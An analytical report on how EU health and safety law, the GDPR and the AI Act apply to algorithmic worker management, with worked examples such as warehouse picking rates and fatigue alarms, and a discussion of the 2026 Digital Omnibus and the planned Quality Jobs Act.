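A warehouse might plan to buy software that sets each picker's hourly picking target and alerts a supervisor when someone falls behind. The employer would start its risk assessment by identifying the hazards. Pickers may rush, skip breaks, lift badly or ignore safety rules near forklifts. Constant monitoring may cause anxiety, and visible rankings may turn colleagues into rivals.

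The employer then has to consider who is exposed. All the pickers are exposed, but the risk is greater for new recruits, pregnant workers and people returning after an injury. Supervisors may also come under pressure to act on every alert.

Article 6 of the Framework Directive lists general principles for choosing measures. They are not a strict ranking, but avoiding risks comes first, instructions come last, and collective protection has priority over individual protection. In the warehouse, the employer could apply them in this order:

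1. Avoid the risk by using the software only to plan routes and total volumes, without individual rates.
2. If individual rates remain, tackle the risk at source with a maximum rate, built-in recovery time and allowances for heavy items and blocked aisles.
3. Adapt the rate to people who need a slower pace, without revealing their medical reasons to supervisors.
4. Add staff at busy times and rotate tasks before offering coaching or protective equipment to individuals.
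5. Train pickers and supervisors in what an alert means and how to challenge it.

Consultation should begin before the employer signs the contract. Pickers could point out that the software doesn't allow for the time they need to fetch a ladder, or that it always flags the slowest tenth, however hard everyone works. A trial with volunteers, like the one in Denmark, could test the rates before they affect anyone's job.

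Employers also need to review the assessment after every software update. The Framework Directive requires them to adjust their measures to changing circumstances, though it doesn't mention software updates. Suppose the software sets each month's target 5% above the previous month's average, and the pickers always meet it. A rate of 100 items an hour becomes 134 after six recalculations, even though nobody has installed a new version. Employers should therefore also review the assessment after any substantial change in the rate.

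The AI Act would add information that the employer could not easily produce alone. The provider must examine foreseeable risks to health and explain those that remain, and the system's logs could help show when the pace rose. If the employer dismissed a picker because of the alerts, the picker could ask for an explanation. *Deployer obligations*, a page from the Austrian regulator RTR, specifies that the explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the provider cannot know how many people work each shift or how crowded the aisles are, and the Act gives the pickers no say in the rate.

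In a GDPR impact assessment, the employer would consider whether it needs a record of every picker's movements, who can see it and how long it is kept. Where an assessment is required, Article 26(9) of the AI Act obliges the employer to use the provider's information in it. The assessment would probably make monitoring less intrusive, but it would not necessarily slow the pace of work. For example, team targets based on anonymous data might satisfy data protection law but still make pickers work fast enough to injure their backs.

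Labour inspectors have started to develop tools for such cases. At the December 2025 summit, Geronimo Grieger of Austria's Central Labour Inspectorate presented a matrix that links digital technologies to psychosocial risks. In its logistics scenario, tracking meant to improve efficiency creates competition and stress, and the employer works with health and safety experts to reduce them.

### EU-OSHA's advice to employers

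In *Towards AI-based and algorithmic worker management systems*, a January 2025 information sheet, EU-OSHA itself advises employers to be open about the data they collect, keep people in control, assess risks as a whole and train workers. It also advises them to inform, consult and involve workers in decisions about a system's design, introduction and use.

The sheet says regulations and ethical frameworks should guide employers, but names neither the AI Act nor the Framework Directive. It also gives no method for setting a safe pace and no timetable for repeating a risk assessment. An employer who followed only this sheet would know what to aim for, but not which of these steps the law requires.

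The sheet's success story about a Belgian car manufacturer looks doubtful. It says the company's training and data monitoring "ensure a balance" between efficiency, job quality and health. At the summit, Armanda Cetrulo presented an EU-OSHA study of two car companies, apparently the same Belgian manufacturer and Italian supplier that appear in the sheet. In Cetrulo's account, the Belgian company put productivity first, and its workers had intense work, little autonomy and high turnover, while the Italian company had involved workers in an extensive risk assessment, and its operators reported less stress. This contrast supports the agency's advice on participation better than the sheet's account does, but the companies differ in size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of consultation.

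### What workers report

The 2025 OSH Pulse survey gives a broader picture. Belli and De Keulenaer (2025), in *OSH Pulse 2025*, report on 28,220 interviews with workers in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Switzerland, conducted in March and April 2025. The EU figures come from 25,688 of these interviews:

| Use or effect of digital technologies | Share of EU workers |
|---|---|
| Automatically allocate tasks, working time or shifts | 27% |
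| Let customers, colleagues or others rate performance | 26% |
| Give automated instructions | 26% |
| Supervise or monitor work and behaviour | 25% |
| Determine the speed or pace of work | 48% |
| Result in working in isolation | 30% |
| Increase workload | 28% |
| Reduce the ability to decide how to work | 16% |

These figures are based on workers' own reports about "digital technologies", which need not involve AI. Some people might have answered yes because of a shared online calendar or a customer feedback form. EU-OSHA's *Use of digital technologies in the workplace* (2025), an infographic based on the survey, presents the first four figures as uses of "algorithms", although the survey question did not mention algorithms.

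Narrower questions produce lower figures. *A new world of work*, by Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, reports that a computer programme monitors the performance of 17% of workers and allocates tasks to 16%. But if Molina and colleagues are right that AIWM often goes unnoticed, some workers will have answered no by mistake.

The survey shows no sign of rapid growth either. The share of workers reporting automatic allocation fell from 30% in 2022 to 27%, though changes to the questionnaire make the comparison uncertain. Forty-five percent of workers said their workplace consults them about stressful aspects of work, which is a broader question than whether it consults them about software.

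Elsbeth de Korte, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, presented further findings from the 2022 survey at the summit. Each increase in the intensity of algorithmic management was associated with a rise of more than 16.5% in health and safety problems. Strong participation, transparency and practices that give workers more autonomy could halve the negative effect on stress and workload. This is the best quantitative support for EU-OSHA's position, but it comes from a single round of answers, and employers who consult workers may also be better employers in other ways.

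### Does existing law suffice?

At the summit in Bilbao on 3 and 4 December 2025, Li Andersson, who chairs the European Parliament's employment committee, called for forward-looking legislation on AI and algorithmic management. Spain's state secretary for employment, Joaquín Pérez Rey, warned that simplifying EU rules must not weaken protection. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, was more concerned with implementation: "Without enforcement, we are talking only about paperwork." Stefania Marassi, a researcher at The Hague University of Applied Sciences, stressed that the Act leaves responsibility for health and safety with those who already have it.

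That last point supports employers who think existing law is enough, a view close to that of the business organisations in EU-OSHA's 2022 brief. The Framework Directive already covers AI, requires consultation and obliges employers to prevent harm from an excessive pace of work. The GDPR limits surveillance, and the AI Act adds duties for providers and employers. If employers ignore the existing duty to consult, a second one may only create more paperwork, especially for small firms. The Swedish and Danish companies negotiated workable solutions without a special law on algorithms.

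BusinessEurope's representative, Kris De Meester, did not make this argument at the summit. In a panel on mental health, De Meester emphasised dialogue and trust, and said that employers had no single view but agreed that the subject was a priority. Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation called for a binding directive on psychosocial risks.

The employers' argument is convincing on the basic duties but weaker on whether workers can use them. Representatives cannot ask for consultation about a system they don't know exists, and they can contribute little if they don't understand it. The Framework Directive does not expressly give them an outside expert or list what employers must disclose about an algorithm. Negotiation worked in Sweden and Denmark partly because the unions were strong, an advantage that workers without a union lack.

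A more specific duty would also be easier to enforce. An inspector can more easily check whether an employer disclosed the variables that determine a picking rate than judge whether a general discussion of new technology was adequate. Germany and Spain have each introduced some of the missing rights, and other countries could do the same without waiting for the EU. The case for making such rights compulsory throughout the EU would be stronger if either country had measured their effect on health. The Commission was already considering new legislation, and it began consultations on a Quality Jobs Act at the time of the summit.

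## 2026: safety monitoring, the amended AI Act and the Quality Jobs Act

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for employment systems and loosened some of its other rules, while the Commission prepared a Quality Jobs Act with new rules on algorithmic management. EU-OSHA's discussion paper on the AI Act, published in April before either was settled, deals with AI that employers install to protect workers.

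### AI meant to protect workers

EU-OSHA's *Enhancing worker health and safety through AI-driven systems* is a 19-page paper dated 23 April 2026. The agency commissioned it from The Hague University of Applied Sciences, where John Bolte, a professor of smart sensor systems, and Stefania Marassi carried out the literature review behind it. The paper covers smart systems that support safety and health, such as wearables, robots and exoskeletons, according to *The future of work*, EU-OSHA's notice announcing it.

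The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *AI Act & AI Systems for Occupational Health and Safety* reports that employers may use AI for safety purposes, but that strict limits or bans apply once a system recognises emotions or monitors workers intensively. The researchers call the line between a permitted safety tool and prohibited surveillance "often razor-thin" and end with open questions for public debate.

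According to EU-OSHA's summary of its December 2025 summit, Kyrillos Spyridopoulos of the consultancy Ecorys presented wrist-worn devices that warn of excessive vibration and insoles that protect people who work alone. Another speaker, Hilde Færevik of Innovation Norway, warned of "function creep", in which monitoring for safety turns into punitive management.

The AI Act classifies an AI system mainly by its purpose, so two identical devices can face different rules. It has no separate category for wearables, robots or exoskeletons.

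A wristband that warns only its wearer about vibration is not on the Annex III list of high-risk uses. If it also shows a supervisor which workers handle their tools badly, it monitors behaviour and probably falls under the employment category. A wearable can also be high-risk under product law, for example if AI performs a safety function in protective equipment that needs approval from an outside body. Under a 2026 amendment, needing such approval only because of a radio transmitter does not make a product high-risk.

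The usual question about a robot is whether its AI is a safety component. Software that stops a robot arm when somebody comes too close is clearly a safety component, and it has come under machinery law since July 2026. If the robot also rates the speed of the person working beside it, the employment category becomes relevant again.

Exoskeletons are harder to classify. A powered exoskeleton that reduces the strain of lifting will usually count as machinery, one designed for rehabilitation may be a medical device, and a simple spring-loaded frame contains no AI.

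Safety tools can be designed to avoid surveilling workers. At the summit, Moritz Schneider of the German Social Accident Insurance presented wearable sensors that detect near-falls. The project aims to give safety specialists a map of where people stumble without identifying anyone, which is enough information for an employer to repair a floor.

### The ban on inferring emotions

The hardest case is Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, which prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Marassi (2025) analysed the ban in *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, a separate article published on a Wolters Kluwer blog a year before the EU-OSHA paper. Marassi explains that the ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and that the Commission approved non-binding guidelines on it two days later. The article also cites recital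 44, where the legislators point to the "limited reliability" of technology said to read states of mind.

Whether the ban covers a system depends partly on the data it uses. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, and the Commission reads the ban as limited to such data. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the ban therefore does not cover inferring emotions from written text. An employer who searches the wording of staff emails for signs of unhappiness does not breach Article 5(1)(f), though the GDPR may well forbid the search. The Forum also finds it unclear whether the ban covers intentions, which appear in the definition but not in the prohibition. Software designed to detect from someone's voice that they plan to resign would raise that question.

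The system must also infer an emotion rather than a physical state. CDT (2025), a digital rights organisation, points out that Recital 18 excludes pain and fatigue from the definition.

The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, so the place where emotion recognition is used matters less. According to CDT, the ban also protects job applicants, so an employer cannot use software to judge a candidate's enthusiasm from a video interview.

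The exception for medical or safety reasons becomes relevant only then, and the Commission reads it narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, not property, and the employer may use the system only where it is necessary and proportionate. A system allowed under the exception is still high-risk under another point of Annex III, so it will have to meet the requirements for that class once they apply.

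The guidelines are less strict about training. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that a call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, but may use such tools for personal training if the results do not reach the human resources department or affect assessment or promotion. Article 5(1)(f) contains no exception for training, so a court could take a stricter view.

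### A fatigue alarm and a stress monitor

A camera system in a lorry cab might sound an alarm when the driver's eyes stay closed for too long. Fatigue is a physical state rather than an emotion, so the system is outside the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work and does not need the safety exception. Recital 18 gives the similar example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. EU-OSHA has published a case study of a headband that monitors the risk of fatigue.

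Suppose a call centre, hoping to prevent burnout, gives its staff wristbands that measure heart rate and sweating and produce a weekly stress score. In its guidelines, the Commission excludes general monitoring of stress levels at work from the exception, and gives systems for detecting burnout or depression as an example of what remains prohibited. Marassi told the summit that the ban has significant implications for some wellness and stress-monitoring tools.

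Devices that detect fatigue and devices that detect emotions may read much the same signals. A change in heart rate can come from tiredness, anxiety or climbing stairs, and the Future of Privacy Forum expects that distinguishing emotions from fatigue will require case-by-case analysis. A supplier might sell a stress score as a "fatigue index". It would still be unlawful for an employer to use the index to find anxious workers, because the ban covers use as well as sale, but an inspector would have to find out how the employer was using it.

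One argument against the ban is that it hinders prevention by removing one way to notice psychosocial risks early. These risks are difficult to see, and many workers hide stress from their managers. EU-OSHA's 2022 publications listed help with monitoring mental health among the possible benefits of AI-based worker management.

It probably does little harm to prevention, though. A stress score shows which worker is stressed, but the cause is often understaffing or an excessive pace, which the OSH Framework Directive requires employers to tackle at source. Employers can identify those causes from overtime records, staff turnover and anonymous questionnaires, without wearable sensors. Monitoring may also add to the stress of workers who fear what their employer will do with the score.

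The AI Act allows the fatigue alarm, but using it could still break other laws. The Act complements other EU and national legislation, so complying with it alone "does not guarantee the lawful use" of these technologies at work, according to EU-OSHA's abstract of the 2026 paper.

An employer that films a lorry driver needs a legal basis under the GDPR, and a further ground if the recordings reveal something about the driver's health. In Germany, the works council would normally have to agree to the camera. The Framework Directive requires the employer to consult drivers about the alarm and to deal with the causes of their tiredness. A haulier that added cameras but kept an exhausting roster could comply with the AI Act and still breach its duty to prevent harm.

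### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

The EU's Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for high-risk employment systems were due to apply. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The omnibus does not change the ban on emotion recognition, the list of high-risk employment uses or the wording of employers' duties.

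The delay also enlarges an exemption for older systems. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems on the market before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 of the omnibus extends this to every unit of the same type and model. A supplier that first sold warehouse software in November 2027 could therefore sell it to a new customer in 2029, and the AI Act would not require that customer to tell its pickers about the software unless its design had changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but there is no such deadline for private employers.

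This could matter more to workers than the sixteen months. Software changes often, and a significant redesign ends the exemption, but workers' representatives may struggle to find out whether an update was significant.

The amendments also weaken the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which required providers and employers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI know enough about it. They must now take measures "to support the development" of that knowledge, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. The Framework Directive's right to safety training is unchanged, as is the AI Act's separate requirement that people who oversee high-risk systems be competent and trained.

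The omnibus moves the EU's Machinery Regulation to a different part of the AI Act's Annex I, so most of the Act will no longer apply directly to AI that is high-risk because it is a machine or a safety component of one. The Commission must instead add equivalent health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Those requirements must reflect the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents. The list omits Article 26, which contains employers' duties. So a manufacturer may have to build a robot to much the same standard as before, but the employer who installs it no longer has a duty under the AI Act to inform workers first. The employer must still consult them under the Framework Directive.

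Three smaller changes also affect workers:

- Providers who decide that a listed system is not high-risk must still register it, but no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons. Authorities can request the full assessment. Unions have no such right.
- Employers may process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias in an AI system, subject to safeguards.
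- The Commission's guidelines on the Act must now cover Article 26. They could explain how early employers should inform workers and in how much detail.

### The dispute over simplification

The official reasons for the omnibus are mainly practical. The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise the Act. According to Recital 40, keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification. Without standards, a small supplier would have had to work out what counted as adequate risk management for recruitment software, and might have paid consultants for advice that conflicted with the later standards. For machinery, the legislators wanted to remove overlaps between two sets of rules.

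The Commission had proposed replacing the AI literacy duty in Article 4 with encouragement from the EU and Member States. BDA, Germany's main employers' confederation, thought this would hardly make a difference in practice, and its *Position paper on the Commission proposal* (2026) called for deleting the article entirely. The European Parliament (2026) and the Council kept a binding duty, so the final law is stricter on this point than both the proposal and BDA's request.

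Unions objected most strongly to the changes on product safety. industriAll Europe, which represents unions in manufacturing, mining and energy, wrote to the Parliament's lead negotiator, Arba Kokalari, arguing that the proposed exclusion would fragment the EU's safety rules rather than simplify compliance. It also warned that a narrower definition of "safety component" could amount to deregulating AI that directly affects workers' health and safety.

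The final definition partly meets the second objection. It excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation, but any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component. This leaves a gap for systems that harm people while working as intended. For example, software that runs a production line too fast has not failed, so it may not be a safety component. It could still be high-risk as an employment system, but only if it monitors individuals or allocates their tasks based on behaviour or traits.

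The first objection depends on what the Commission writes into the Machinery Regulation. One advantage for workers is that this regulation already requires manufacturers to address psychological stress from interaction with a machine. The loss of the employer's duties is harder to defend as simplification, because those duties don't overlap with anything in the Machinery Regulation, which governs products.

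KAN (2026), the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, commented on the proposal in March. Its position statement starts with the Act's two aims, legal certainty for innovators and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Standards are supposed to serve both aims, so their delay is a problem for those who defend the original timetable, under which the Act's duties would have applied with little agreement on what they required.

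The European Trade Union Confederation continued its criticism after the law came into force. EUROGIP's *The European Trade Union Confederation's position on the adoption of the Omnibus* (2026) reports on an article by two of the confederation's leaders, Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani, who warn in its title that simpler AI rules "must not mean weaker safety".

### The Quality Jobs Act

The Commission opened the second phase of its consultation with employers' organisations and unions on the Quality Jobs Act in July 2026. AI in staff management is one of the main chapters of the planned law, according to money.ro's *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii* (2026). On 30 November, *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reported that Commission Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt its proposal in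 early December. Parliament and the Council would still have to agree on the proposal before it could give workers new rights.

The labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano argue that existing laws each protect workers but leave gaps in ordinary employment. They also cite a survey in which nearly half of EU employers distrust AI for staffing decisions, yet 42% already use it. The 42% figure is far higher than Eurofound's for automated task allocation and monitoring, but Eurofound counts workers rather than employers, and a company may use AI only for recruitment.

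The closest model for the new chapter is the Platform Work Directive of 2024, which Member States had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the directive gives people who work through digital platforms rights to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions. Platforms must also assess the psychosocial and ergonomic risks of these systems, and may not use them in a way that puts undue pressure on workers.

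The table sets EU-OSHA's main requests beside the two laws and beside Aloisi and De Stefano's demands.

| EU-OSHA's publications ask for | AI Act, for high-risk systems | Platform Work Directive, for platforms | Aloisi and De Stefano want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation from the design stage onwards | Notice to workers before use | Consultation on new systems and substantial changes, with an expert for representatives | Collective bargaining over introduction and design |
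| Repeated assessment of health risks at work | Risk management by the provider | Assessment of psychosocial and ergonomic risks by the platform | Compulsory risk assessments |
| People in control of decisions | Human oversight and a right to an explanation | Human review, and a person must decide on dismissal | Independent human review |

The directive comes close to meeting the recommendations in EU-OSHA's publications, but only for platforms. A courier employed by a delivery app has a specific right to have the software assessed for health risks, at least where national law has implemented the directive. A warehouse picker whose software sets a similar pace has to rely on the general duties in the Framework Directive. Extending the platform rules to all employers would remove this gap, which reflects the order in which the EU legislated more than any difference in risk.

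The employers' objection that the Framework Directive already covers consultation and risk assessment would be weaker against rules on matters the directive omits, such as human review of decisions about individuals. Aloisi and De Stefano also want the law to ban intrusive surveillance and keep employers responsible for software they buy.

On participation, they go beyond most of EU-OSHA's requests by calling for collective bargaining, not just consultation. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. Three firms are a small sample, Germany has strong works councils, and job quality is not the same as health. Still, the result weakens the claim that participation must reduce productivity. Because the experiment concerned consultation, it supports EU-OSHA's request more directly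 than their call for bargaining.

The demand for bargaining is harder to meet under the EU treaties. The Council needs only a qualified majority to adopt minimum rules on health and safety or on informing and consulting workers. Rules on collective representation, including co-determination, need unanimity, so one government could block them. The Commission may therefore find it easier to propose strong consultation rights than a duty to reach agreement.

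Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026) reports that Susanna Salovaara, head of the Finnish unions' joint office in Brussels, fears that the political climate will weaken the planned rules.
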